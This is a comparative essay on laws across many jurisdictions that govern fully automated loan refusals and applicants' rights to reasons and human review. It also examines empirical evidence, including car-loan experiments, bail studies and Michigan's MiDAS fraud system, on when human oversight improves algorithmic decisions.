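The woman whose bank refused her a €5,000 loan would have had different rights in Nairobi, Seoul or Denver. Suppose that in each place a private lender's software estimates her risk of default at 12% and refuses her within seconds, and no employee sees the application.

The laws that would govern this refusal fall into three groups. Some prohibit a lender from letting software decide alone unless an exception applies. Others permit it but let the applicant challenge the result. American federal law requires only that the lender give reasons. A law's group does not reliably indicate whether the applicant can reach a person. South Africa's law is in the first group but does not guarantee her contact with anyone, while Quebec's permits the automated refusal and entitles her to write to an employee.

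| Law | Family | Constitutional or statutory basis | May software refuse alone? | What must the lender tell her? | Must a person reconsider? | Who enforces? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Prohibition | Charter, Arts 7 and 8; GDPR, Art. 22; Consumer Credit Directive, Art. 18 | Only under an exception | That it used automated processing; an explanation on request | Yes, on request | National authorities, courts |
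| Kenya | Prohibition | Constitution, Art. 31; Data Protection Act, s. 35 | Only under an exception | In writing, that software alone decided | Yes, on request | Data Commissioner, courts |
| South Africa | Prohibition | Constitution, s. 14; Protection of Personal Information Act, s. 71 | Yes, for a contract, with safeguards | Enough about the logic to let her respond | No, but she can make representations | Information Regulator, courts |
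| UK | Permission | Human Rights Act; UK GDPR, Arts 22A to 22D | Yes, with safeguards | Information about the decision | Yes, on request | ICO, courts |
| Quebec | Permission | Quebec Charter, s. 5; private-sector privacy act, s. 12.1 | Yes | That software alone decided; reasons on request | An employee able to review must be open to her comments | Commission d'accès à l'information, courts |
| Brazil | Permission | Constitution, Art. 5; General Data Protection Law, Art. 20 | Yes | Criteria and procedures, on request | No, software may do the review | Data protection authority, courts |
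| China | Permission | Personal Information Protection Law, Art. 24 | Yes, unless she objects | An explanation on request | Implied if she objects | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators, courts |
| South Korea | Permission | Constitution, Art. 17; Personal Information Protection Act, Art. 37-2 | Yes | Published criteria; an explanation on request | Usually not for a loan | Data protection and financial regulators |
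| Colorado | Permission | Senate Bill 26-189 | Yes | The software's role, within 30 days | On request, if "commercially reasonable" | Attorney general only |
| California | Permission | California Consumer Privacy Act and its regulations | Yes | Advance notice, where the rules apply | Through an opt-out or appeal, where the rules apply | Privacy agency, attorney general |
| US federal law | Reasons only | Equal Credit Opportunity Act; Regulation B | Yes | The principal reasons | No | Federal agencies, courts |

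### Prohibition with exceptions

In the EU, the lender needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, and the applicant can ask for a review under the Consumer Credit Directive even if staff took part in the refusal.

Section 35 of Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 repeats the GDPR's prohibition and its exceptions for contracts, authorising laws and consent. Unlike Article 22, it also requires the lender to tell her in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that the decision was fully automated. She may then ask the lender to reconsider or to make a new decision that is not based solely on automated processing. The lender must consider whatever she sends, comply with her request and tell her the outcome in writing. These duties apply whichever exception the lender relies on, so section 35 gives her more rights on paper than Article 22 does.

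The Kenyan section sets no fixed deadline, only a "reasonable" period. It also makes no allowance for small loans that an app advances by phone within minutes, where an employee's time may cost more than the lender earns, as with the headphones sold on credit.

South Africa kept an older European model. Section 71 of its Protection of Personal Information Act prohibits solely automated decisions based on a profile of, among other things, a person's creditworthiness. It allows such a decision in connection with a contract if the lender either grants the request or takes "appropriate measures", much the same formula as in the EU's 1995 directive. Because the decision need only be connected with a contract, the European dispute over whether automation is "necessary" hardly arises.

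The appropriate measures must let the applicant make representations and give her enough information about the underlying logic to do so. The section does not require a person to read her representations. A lender might just correct her data and run the software again, although a court could well decide that representations to a machine are no safeguard. Section 62 of South Africa's National Credit Act also requires the lender to give her the dominant reason for a refusal in writing if she asks, whether a person or software made the decision.

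In Kenya and South Africa, the applicant might also invoke the constitution against a private lender, which she usually cannot do in Europe. Kenya's Bill of Rights binds all persons, and South Africa's binds private parties where the nature of the right allows it. Both constitutions require courts to consider less restrictive means when a law limits a right. In practice, the statutes still matter most. South African courts expect people to rely first on the legislation that gives effect to a right, so her case there would depend largely on section 71.

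### Permission with a right to challenge

British law belongs in this family since February 2026, because a lender no longer needs an exception but must offer human intervention on request.

Quebec has never prohibited fully automated loan refusals, but section 12.1 of its *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (1993), added by a 2021 reform, regulates decisions based "exclusively" on automated processing. The lender must tell the applicant that software alone made the decision, no later than when it announces the refusal. If she asks, it must also tell her what personal information it used, the reasons and the principal factors and parameters behind the decision, and that she has the right to have the information corrected. She must be able to submit observations to an employee "in a position to review the decision".

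That phrase ought to exclude someone with no power to change the result. But the section does not expressly require the employee to reconsider, to reply or to give reasons for confirming the refusal. A careful lender will do all three anyway, but a lender that doesn't can argue that it only had to listen.

The Quebec act is stricter about data. A lender may not turn her away for refusing to disclose information unless it needs the information for the contract, the law authorises it to collect the information, or it reasonably believes that her request is unlawful. In case of doubt, the act treats the information as unnecessary, so she avoids the usual difficulty with the necessity test. The act also requires lenders to keep the information they used to make a decision for at least a year, so she has time to find the mistake.

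Section 12.1 has two large gaps. First, it does not apply if an employee takes part in the decision. Second, banks in Canada are federally regulated and normally fall under a federal privacy act that has no equivalent rule, so the section most clearly protects people who borrow from credit unions and other provincially regulated lenders.

Brazil came close to guaranteeing a human reviewer. Its General Data Protection Law of 2018 originally gave people the right to a review "by a natural person" of fully automated decisions that affect their interests, including decisions about their credit profile. A presidential measure removed those words that December, before the law took effect. In 2019, Congress voted to restore the requirement and to let the data protection authority adjust it to a firm's size and the amount of data it processes. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the provision that July,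 and Congress did not override him.

The government argued that human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and that it would hurt credit analysis, reduce the supply of credit and even affect inflation. This seems exaggerated, because people would have to request the review. At the bank in the earlier example, one employee could handle all the requests at a cost of €0.45 per refusal. The vetoed paragraph already took small firms into account.

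Article 20 now gives only a right to a review, which the same program or another one may carry out. Such a review can correct the entry for the €900 debt, but it cannot weigh a new employment contract that the model does not use. Omissions like this are a better reason to have a human reviewer than errors in the data.

She can also ask for the criteria and procedures behind the refusal, but the lender may withhold trade secrets. If it does, the authority may audit the system for discrimination, though it is not required to.

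China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, looks stronger. Article 24 requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and bars unreasonable differences in price and other terms. If a decision significantly affects the applicant's interests, she may demand an explanation and refuse to accept a decision made only by automated means. The law lacks the GDPR's exceptions for contracts and consent. Article 6 adds a necessity test by requiring firms to process data in the way that least affects people's interests.

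But Article 24 does not specify what happens after she objects. The natural reading is that an employee must then decide her application. The article sets no deadline or standard for that decision, and the lender may still refuse her the loan.

South Korea grants the same right, but with exceptions that cover nearly all loan applications. Since March 2024, Article 37-2 of its Personal Information Protection Act has let people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. The right does not apply if the firm relies on consent, on a specific legal provision or on the need to conclude or perform a contract. The applicant still has the right to an explanation, and the lender must publish its criteria and procedures.

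A separate Korean statute on credit information is more useful to her. It lets her ask whether software evaluated her and what the main criteria were, submit information in her favour, and request a recalculation after correcting a mistake. As in Brazil, a recalculation does not require human judgment.

### Colorado starts again

From 1 January 2027, two states' rules on automated decisions will add to the reasons that Regulation B already requires.

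Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 that never took effect. The law was meant to protect consumers from discrimination by high-risk AI systems, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), approved on 14 May, replaced it with duties to give notice, correct data and offer review. The new law leaves discrimination to existing law.

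The new act covers software that "materially influences" an important decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. So the act can still cover a lender when a loan officer reads the file, whereas in Quebec her review might take the lender outside the law. The act has no size threshold and applies to nonprofits too, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). It excludes fraud prevention and money-laundering controls, much as the EU's AI Act keeps fraud detection off its high-risk list. Although the act lists public benefits among the decisions it covers, Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law believes the act does not bind state and local governments.

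Within 30 days of a refusal, the lender must describe the decision and the software's role in it, and tell the applicant how to correct her data and request a human review. She can have the €900 debt corrected but not the 12% figure, because the act exempts predictions and scores from correction.

A refusal letter under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act counts as the Colorado notice if it also contains what Colorado requires, including the software's role and the applicant's new rights. This rule covers only notices, so the lender must still offer a review.

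The reviewer must be someone who has the authority to override the decision, considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". But the lender must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under rules the department adopted on 19 November 2026, that depends on factors such as the harm to the consumer, the cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) adds that a company declining a review must support its position with specific evidence.

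This applies balancing to a safeguard, as in *Mathews v Eldridge*, except that the lender does the first weighing. A bank that earns €300 on a good loan would struggle to prove that a €15 review is unreasonable, but a shop that earns €3 would find it easier.

The extent of the review is less certain. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), described a store's software refusing a shopper a credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the shopper's score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. Under that approach, a reviewer might never read our applicant's new employment contract. But the draft also expected a reviewer to consider new evidence when the software had lacked important information, which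 is closer to her case. The department revised the draft before adopting the final rules.

For now, nobody can enforce the act. Consumers have no right to sue under it, so only the attorney general can enforce it, and a federal court order restrains him. The AI company xAI had challenged the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department joined the case in April 2026. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, until 17 December, to ask the court to block the act. The attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

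The order postpones enforcement and, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), also bars later action over any violation that occurs before that waiting period ends. If the court takes until March, a lender that ignores a request for review in January may never be penalized for it, even if Colorado wins.

Lenders could expect leniency after that as well. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a firm 60 days to fix a fixable violation, unless the firm broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The department has also said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this promise does not bind future enforcement and gives businesses nothing concrete to plan around. Applicants have the opposite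 complaint, since a refusal caused by ordinary carelessness falls outside the department's focus.

### California's rules and the missing borrowers

California's privacy agency (CPPA) adopted its regulations on 24 July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026 (CPPA, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*). The duties on automated decisions apply a year later (CPPA, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025). These duties cover decisions about financial and lending services (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

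On paper, these rules give an applicant more than Colorado's do. Before using the software, a business must explain how it works and what happens to people who opt out. It must then either let her opt out, in which case it decides her application by another process, or let her appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Most lenders would presumably offer the appeal, because their process then stays the same for everyone who does not request one. These duties do not apply if a person with the authority to change the decision can interpret the software's output and analyses it together with other relevant information.

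But most borrowers will never use these rights. The regulations are based on the California Consumer Privacy Act, which exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. That includes what people tell a lender when they apply for a personal or household loan, even if the lender refuses them. The California act also exempts much of what credit agencies report. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's act covers data that California's rules leave out.

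A Californian who is refused $5,000 for a family car probably has only her federal right to reasons. A self-employed florist who is refused the same sum for a delivery van may have a right to an appeal, because federal financial privacy law does not cover business loans. This right applies only if the lender is large enough, for instance with annual revenue above roughly $28 million. It is hard to see why the florist should need a human reviewer more than the family does.

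### Where somebody enforces the right

Enforcement is easiest to find in the EU, where regulators have fined Uber over automated suspensions and two German lenders over unexplained refusals. The *SCHUFA* ruling also began there, with one woman's complaint. In the United States, applicants can complain to an agency or sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The right to sue matters more now that the federal consumer bureau has withdrawn its guidance on complex models. The British provisions are only ten months old.

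Regulators elsewhere have concentrated on other problems, and none of the following cases tested the right to contest an automated refusal. In September 2023 Kenya's data commissioner fined Mulla Pride, which ran two loan apps, almost 3 million shillings for using people's contact details to send threatening messages about debts. South Africa's Information Regulator imposed its first fine, of 5 million rand, on the country's justice department after a security failure. China fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan in 2022, mainly for excessive data collection.

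Brazil's Superior Court of Justice applied Article 20 in 2024, when it held that a ride-hailing platform must tell a driver why it suspended his profile and that he may request a review. The court also accepted that a platform may suspend someone immediately for serious misconduct. There seem to be no prominent penalties yet under Quebec's section 12.1 or South Korea's Article 37-2, and for most borrowers those rights still exist mainly in law rather than in practice.

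In Quebec, a lender that fails to disclose an automated decision, or gives the applicant no chance to comment, risks an administrative penalty of up to C$10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. It can avoid the penalty by promising the regulator to remedy the failure and then doing so. If the lender infringed the applicant's rights intentionally or through gross fault and injured her, a court must award her at least C$1,000 in punitive damages. That may be too little to pay a lawyer for a single case, but a lender that treats 10,000 applicants the same way could owe C$10 million.

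## Whether human oversight improves decisions

Laws that give a refused applicant access to a person are based on the assumption that the person will often decide better than the software. Researchers have tested this assumption in lending, hiring and criminal justice. The results depend largely on whether the person has information that the software lacks.

### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

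*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes, which showed how productive an employee they would be. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

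The researchers then trained software to predict these results. A "generic" AI used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. It favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. A "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, alone or with advice from one of the AIs, and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

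| Average result | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid per 100 lent, bankers' own choices | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Points repaid if bankers had followed the AI | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Sums solved, recruiters' own choices | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved if recruiters had followed the AI | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

Without AI, the professionals chose no better than chance, and AI advice did not help because they mostly disregarded it. Even when the advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Despite the warning, they were no more willing to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one.

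The generic AI still affected whom the professionals chose. Professionals working alone slightly favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men and disadvantaged Italians. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, adds that the fair AI did not remove the nationality bias, because people overrode it in favour of applicants they preferred. Under the AI Act, overseers are meant to beware of automation bias, but the main problem in this experiment was the opposite, algorithm aversion.

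The experiment is good evidence that adding a person does not by itself remove discrimination. It is weaker evidence about whether people can correct a model's mistakes, because the professionals saw only the facts the AI had and could not telephone an employer or ask for a receipt. The comparison may also overstate the AI's performance, since the researchers trained it on the same 528 applicants and kept none back for a final test.

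In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. A bank employee who reviews a refusal will therefore not necessarily represent the applicant's interests. These professionals also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

### Green's case against oversight policies

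Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. The evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight the policies expect of them. The policies also make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can point to the official in charge instead of fixing the software. Green concludes that such policies create "a false sense of security" and help agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility.

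This criticism has become more relevant as human oversight has spread. American policymakers increasingly treat a human in the loop as the default answer to the risks of AI in government, according to Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026). In Britain, 84% of organisations that have adopted AI say they check its output, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), but this figure does not show whether the checks catch errors.

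*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of American bail decisions by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, supports the first part of Green's argument. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. A minority of judges used their discretion well, but a rule that requires "a human" does not ensure that the reviewer is one of them.

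Better software may make human oversight worse. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* develops a formal model in which people pay less attention as an AI improves, because checking it seems less worthwhile. A person with an excellent AI can then do worse than a person with a mediocre one. Dell'Acqua tested this by hiring 181 recruiters to review 44 CVs, and those with the better AI judged the applications less accurately.

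Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and then obtain democratic approval before it starts. He does not propose removing people from government decisions. The evidence requirement resembles the suitability step of proportionality review, applied to the safeguard instead of the system. The standard is demanding, but the lending studies show that an organisation can collect such evidence.

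### Car loans decided by people and by software

Some of the best evidence on automated lending comes from an American lender that buys car loans from dealers. From the start of 2013, the lender randomly assigned each application to a human underwriter or to software. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that the software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than the underwriters' loans.

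The study's earlier draft, *Human vs. Machine* (2020), covers about 140,000 loans, mostly to people with poor credit. In that draft, 23.5% of the human underwriters' loans defaulted, so the software's advantage was about 1.6 percentage points, or roughly 16 fewer defaults per 1,000 loans.

People and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. Software did better on complicated ones, such as those where the borrower had a low credit score, heavy debts and an earlier bankruptcy. Many people would expect the opposite, since difficult cases seem to call for human judgment. The researchers suggest that underwriters struggled to combine so many variables.

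Incentives also affected the underwriters' decisions. They earned commission and competed with other lenders for each loan, which gave them reason to offer overly generous terms. The lender restricted high-risk loans above 125% of the car's value, and human-approved loans clustered at that limit. Just below the limit, human-approved loans were 40.2% more likely to default within three years than software-approved loans.

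These findings are less clearly good for applicants. Borrowers paid about 0.44 percentage points more interest when software made the decisions, which accounts for part of the extra profit. The researchers also had no data on rejected applications, so they could not tell whether people or software turned away more borrowers who would have repaid. The experiment compared software with people working in its place, so it did not test what happens when a person reviews the software's decisions.

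### Lenders who know more than the model

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested a combination of human judgment and automated recommendations. They worked with a company that supplies credit scores and recommended credit limits to 428 businesses that sell goods to other firms on credit. Half of the businesses, chosen at random, received a slider that let them adjust each recommended limit. The other half kept the existing system.

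In the following two months, late payments fell by 13% more among the businesses with the slider. The improvement came almost entirely from private firms without social media accounts, about which the model had little information. The slider made no detectable difference for private firms with accounts. Where several suppliers competed for a customer, the businesses with the slider got worse payers, perhaps because they accepted more risk to win orders.

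The experiment involved suppliers rather than banks, and two months is a short time to judge a credit decision. Businesses in the control group could already depart from the recommendations to varying degrees, so the experiment shows the effect of increasing discretion rather than introducing it. But it does identify a plausible reason why discretion helps, since suppliers adjusted the limits most for customers about whom they had recorded comments, such as a promise to pay eventually in return for generous terms.

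Other fields show a similar pattern. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found in an experiment that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, while information about the patient's context did.

More recent evidence comes from a Chinese lender to small businesses. Its software decided every application from 2021 until mid-2023, when the lender brought loan officers back. A cap on interest rates had led the software to reject so many applicants that the lender's business could not grow. The software now makes a recommendation based on more than 20,000 variables, and an officer decides after talking to the applicant online for about half an hour.

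In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with what the AI's recommendations would have earned. Loan officers improved the result in 52% of cases but lowered profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent on average. They did better when they drew on facts that are hard to put into a database, such as whether relatives would support the borrower or why the borrower was involved in a lawsuit. They did worse with complicated applications, with people they knew, on Friday evenings when weekly targets were due, and in the half hour before dinner.

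The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that the officers approved. The officers' decisions cost the lender a little money on average, but many of the borrowers would not have received loans without them. The study covers only approved loans, however, so it does not show how often officers turned down people whom the AI would have accepted.

These results help reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. In a German case study of consumer credit, HIIG, a Berlin research institute on the internet and society, concludes that human judgment is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. The car loan experiment suggests that people do worst in difficult cases. A case can be difficult, however, because the file contains too many facts to combine or because it lacks an important one. Software is better at combining many facts, but a person can ask for the missing one if the lender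 gives them time.

A reviewer also needs to know which recommendations to doubt. Tian Lu of Arizona State University ran a field experiment with loan officers, published as *The Power of Disagreement*. He explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the officers improved on an already accurate algorithm when they overrode it in a small number of cases, but made decisions worse when they disagreed with it often. Officers who could see the main factors behind each recommendation did not override the algorithm much more often, but they chose their cases better, especially when those factors seemed to contradict one another. They wrongly refused fewer loans without significantly increasing bad ones.

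Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, likewise found that officers at an Asian microloan company decided best when they had both extensive information and the software's explanations. The combination also reduced gender bias. Explanations thus help reviewers as well as applicants, although the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also saw explanations and gained nothing from them. Those professionals had only six facts about each person, so they may have had little to check an explanation against.

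The 2025 and 2026 studies therefore qualify Green's criticism more than they refute it. People can improve on a good model, but the gains are small and depend on working conditions that a legal requirement for human involvement does not create.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. The software was so bad that almost any careful check would have helped. Michigan Public (2015) reports that MiDAS compared what claimants had told the agency with what their employers reported. When the two did not match, the system could issue a finding of fraud without anyone looking at the case. The agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest.

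A mismatch often had an innocent cause. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin, whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She halved each payment and reported the result as her weekly income, while her employer reported what she had earned each week. If she earned $250 one week and $150 the next, for example, she would report $200 for both. The total was right, but MiDAS flagged the mismatch as fraud, and she needed a year and a half to clear her name. Australia's Robodebt scheme involved a similar error, except that the government did the averaging.

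The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. Many accounts give an error rate of 93%, which comes from a first review of 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone, as The Guardian reported. The final figures, in Michigan's Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), cover 62,784 penalties against which nobody had appealed:

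| Who made the fraud finding | Cases | Share reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

According to the agency, most of the reversed cases involved people who had been overpaid but had not intended to defraud anyone, so a reversal does not mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The fourfold penalty depended on intent. The computer could detect a discrepancy but had no good evidence of intent, while an official could at least have asked the claimant about it.

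The conclusion that investigators halved the error rate assumes that both groups of cases started out alike, with 85 wrong accusations in every 100. Dismissing cases at random would then have left that share unchanged. To reduce it to 44% while keeping all 15 sound accusations, investigators would have had to dismiss about 73 of the 85 wrong ones, which would be an impressive result.

But the agency did not assign cases at random, and those it referred to investigators may have had stronger evidence of fraud from the start. The figures also include only people who received a penalty, so they omit anyone investigators cleared at the time. The comparison is therefore consistent with a large benefit from human review but does not establish it.

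Human involvement was not enough. Nearly 10,000 cases handled by investigators still ended in findings that the agency later withdrew. Human decisions were still fallible after the automatic findings stopped. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified the agency's decision in 41% of the appeals they decided, though these appeals included disputes about matters other than fraud, and claimants often brought new evidence.

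The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million in 2017. Claimants won a further $20 million settlement almost nine years after the events, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). A new state law also bars the agency from finding fraud without human verification, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. That rule would have stopped the 40,195 findings made by computer alone, but not necessarily the errors in the other group.

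### When review lowers the error rate

A reviewer can correct the software's mistakes but can also spoil its correct results. Let *e* be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *b* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer turns into errors. The error rate after review is *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *b*. Review therefore lowers the error rate only if

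*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *b*

This is the same as requiring *e* to be greater than *b* / (*b* + *c*).

Suppose that reviewers correct 40% of the software's errors and wrongly change 3% of its correct decisions. Their review reduces the error rate only if the software is wrong more than about 7% of the time. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, review raises the error rate to 5.85%. The software may have been wrong in 30% of the decisions that people challenge, and the same reviewers would reduce that rate to 20.1%.

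The reviewers are equally skilled in both situations. In the first, there are 19 correct decisions for every wrong one, so the harm from making a small share of the correct decisions wrong outweighs the benefit of fixing a much larger share of the wrong ones. False positives in searches for rare crimes follow similar arithmetic.

Suppose the software makes 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong, and 300 people challenge theirs.

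| What staff review | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Every decision | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| The 300 challenged decisions | 36 | 6 | 470 |

Reviewing every decision takes more than 30 times as much work as reviewing only the challenged ones and produces 115 more errors. It also becomes harder to justify as the software improves. If the software errs in only 2% of cases, the same reviewers would raise the error rate to 4.14%, and Dell'Acqua's model suggests that they would also pay less attention.

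An organisation can change the result by making reviewers more careful about overriding. Suppose a bank requires a written, evidence-based reason for each override. Its staff now correct only 30% of errors but wrongly change only 1% of correct decisions. Reviewing all 10,000 decisions then leaves 445 errors, compared with 500 without review. The rule helps even though it makes reviewers miss more of the software's mistakes. This fits Lu's finding that selective overrides work better than frequent ones.

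A bank that tests its reviewers with invented files should include both correct and mistaken decisions. Otherwise, a reviewer who overturned everything would get a perfect score. The test needs many correct decisions because reviewers rarely overturn them by mistake. For example, a reviewer who does so 3% of the time would overturn only one or two in a sample of 50. Meeting the ICO's criteria for authority and training does not show whether a reviewer improves decisions.

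The condition also treats all errors as equally bad, but often they are not. Suppose that a benefits office decides to stop 10,000 people's payments, wrongly in 500 cases, and that staff review every decision before it takes effect. They prevent 200 people from losing money they are owed, but also continue payments to 285 people who are not entitled to them, so there are 85 more errors than there would be without review. Leaving aside its cost, the review is still worth having if wrongly stopping a payment is more than about 1.4 times as bad as wrongly continuing one, as it probably is when people need the money for rent.

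This is a good argument for concentrating review on adverse decisions. If staff also reviewed approvals, they would overturn some correct ones, causing the harm that review was meant to prevent.

### Choosing which cases to review

Challenges help select cases for review because people who know of a mistake have a reason to complain and can often supply the missing fact. This raises both the error rate among reviewed cases and the share of errors that staff can correct. In the example, however, the other 9,700 decisions contain 410 errors, and the people affected may not know enough to object.

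Software can help people decide by reporting when it is uncertain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyses two ways of using this signal under British law. In "selective abstention", the system hides an uncertain prediction and a person decides without it. In "selective friction", the person sees the prediction with a warning.

When a model is uncertain, warning the loan officer and hiding the prediction can both disadvantage groups about whom the lender has little data. If a model is uncertain about 10% of long-standing residents and 40% of recent immigrants, then out of 1,000 applicants from each group, 100 residents and 400 immigrants would have to wait for a loan officer, even if their finances were similar. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this can amount to unlawful discrimination unless the lender can justify it as proportionate. They consider a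 warning easier to justify than hiding the prediction because it gives the officer more information, but they accept that it is uncertain whether a warning leads to better decisions.

Baum and Laux distinguish people who form their own judgment alongside a system from those whose judgment depends on what the system shows them. Only the first group can provide an independent check, which is a reason to hide the prediction at first. A bank could get some of the benefits of both independent judgment and the score by having the officer record a provisional view before seeing the score.

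An uncertainty signal also has to reflect how close a case is to the cutoff for the decision. The measure that Sargeant and colleagues use is highest when the predicted probability is 50%. If a bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 10%, the measure would rate an applicant at 40% as more uncertain than our applicant at 12%, even though her refusal is more clear-cut. The measure also doesn't show whether a file is complicated or incomplete. The lending studies suggest that a bank should look for files with missing facts, such as a recent change of job, and send them to someone who can ask about those facts.

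### Dignity and accountability

People may want a human decision-maker for reasons other than accuracy. The ICO cites a survey in which 91% of British adults were concerned that computers would increasingly make important decisions about them without human involvement. *Better together*, an article on human oversight under the AI Act, describes fairness as including accountability and empathy as well as the prevention of bias.

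Human involvement can also change how people respond to a decision. In a field experiment at a large European savings bank, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) gave customers investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a banker who had the final say. According to the abstract of *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, the banker did not make the advice worse, and customers followed it more often, especially when the decision was risky, and were better off as a result. But if a banker made customers equally willing to accept bad advice, that would be the false security that Green describes.

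The value of being heard depends on whether the reviewer listens. An employee who approves four hundred refusals a day doesn't listen to any of the applicants, so her involvement does nothing for their dignity and only gives the bank someone to blame. Review on request is better in this respect because it gives a hearing to the people who want one, in the cases where a hearing is most likely to correct a mistake.

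An official can be accountable for an automated system without the power to override its individual decisions, by explaining those decisions, correcting the data and stopping the system when it fails. In Michigan, an official who had to defend each batch of fraud findings might have noticed the problem sooner than one who had to sign each finding.

Some decisions are serious enough that a person should take responsibility for them before they take effect, even if this produces slightly more errors overall. An accusation of fraud is one, because it is a judgment about someone's honesty and the accused should be able to answer it. How many extra errors to accept is a question of values, and the people who would suffer those errors have an interest in the answer. An authority that requires a human decision for this reason should say so and give the official time to hear the person affected.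 It should not present the official's involvement as proof that the decisions are accurate unless it has measured their accuracy.
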